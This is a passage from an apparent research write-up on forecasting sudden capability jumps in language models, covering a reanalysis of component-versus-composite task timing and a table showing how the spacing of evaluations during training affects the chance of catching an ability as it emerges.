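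To allow for this, Wang compared each composite task's own components with other simple tasks. The advantage for components fell from 13 points to 3, with a range that included zero. For those figures, Wang dated each task by its accuracy averaged over training. When Wang instead used the moment of steepest improvement, which is closer to the timing of a jump, components did 7 points worse than other simple tasks, again with a range that included zero.

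The reanalysis also found faults in the tasks. Six composites were in practice the same as a simple task. For example, reversing a single letter changes nothing. Some components had stricter answer formats than the composites built from them. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81 percent on giving a first letter in capitals but 7 percent on giving the first letter. The mismatch in formats probably explains some cases in which a model seemed to learn a composite before its components.

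Wang didn't recalculate the correlation of 0.81 or the R² values, and four models are too few to settle the question. The unrelated simple tasks kept the same order more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, but only in 59 percent of comparisons when ordered by their moment of steepest improvement. The tasks therefore seem to share an order, but only loosely, and the evidence that component tasks give warning of gains on composite tasks is weak.

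### How far apart to place the tests

Since forecasts can miss a jump, developers also need to test models while they train. How much a test can reveal depends partly on how long ago the last one was. If a developer tests each time compute has grown by a factor r, and an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete while compute grows by a smaller factor w, the chance that a test falls during the rise is

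ln w / ln r

This assumes that the rise is equally likely to start anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic axis.

| Growth in compute during the rise | Test at every 25% increase | Test at every doubling | Test at every fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 43% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If developers test a model at every fourfold increase in compute, a test a quarter of the way through a training run is followed by no other until the end. Testing at every doubling would add one test, at the halfway point. Covering a hundredfold range of compute takes about four tests at fourfold intervals, seven at doublings and 21 at increases of 25 percent.

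For a rise as narrow as 3 percent, even tests at the closest spacing in the table would usually show only a low score followed by a high one. The developer would still discover the ability at the next test, but would have no intermediate result to act on. Closer tests would shorten the time the model had the ability without anyone knowing.

Finetuning before each test could give earlier warning, because a test would then need to fall within the range of compute where a forecast is possible, not within the rise. On CommonsenseQA, that range began at a level of compute 1.9 times below the one at which the score started to rise. Tests at every fourfold increase in compute would have fallen within it 46 percent of the time, and tests at every doubling 93 percent. On MMLU, the range began 4.3 times below the rise, so tests at every fourfold increase would have been frequent enough.

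Testing more often doesn't help if the success rate is too low for the test to detect, so a developer may also need many attempts per question, as in PassUntil.

Frequent testing is difficult when each test needs human experts or a long experiment, as Patel and colleagues point out. A developer could often run quick measurements, such as the probability the model assigns to the steps in a worked solution, and do the full test sooner than planned if they change. Saving checkpoints between tests would also let the developer find out later when a rise in the test score began, and whether any of the quick measurements had changed before it.
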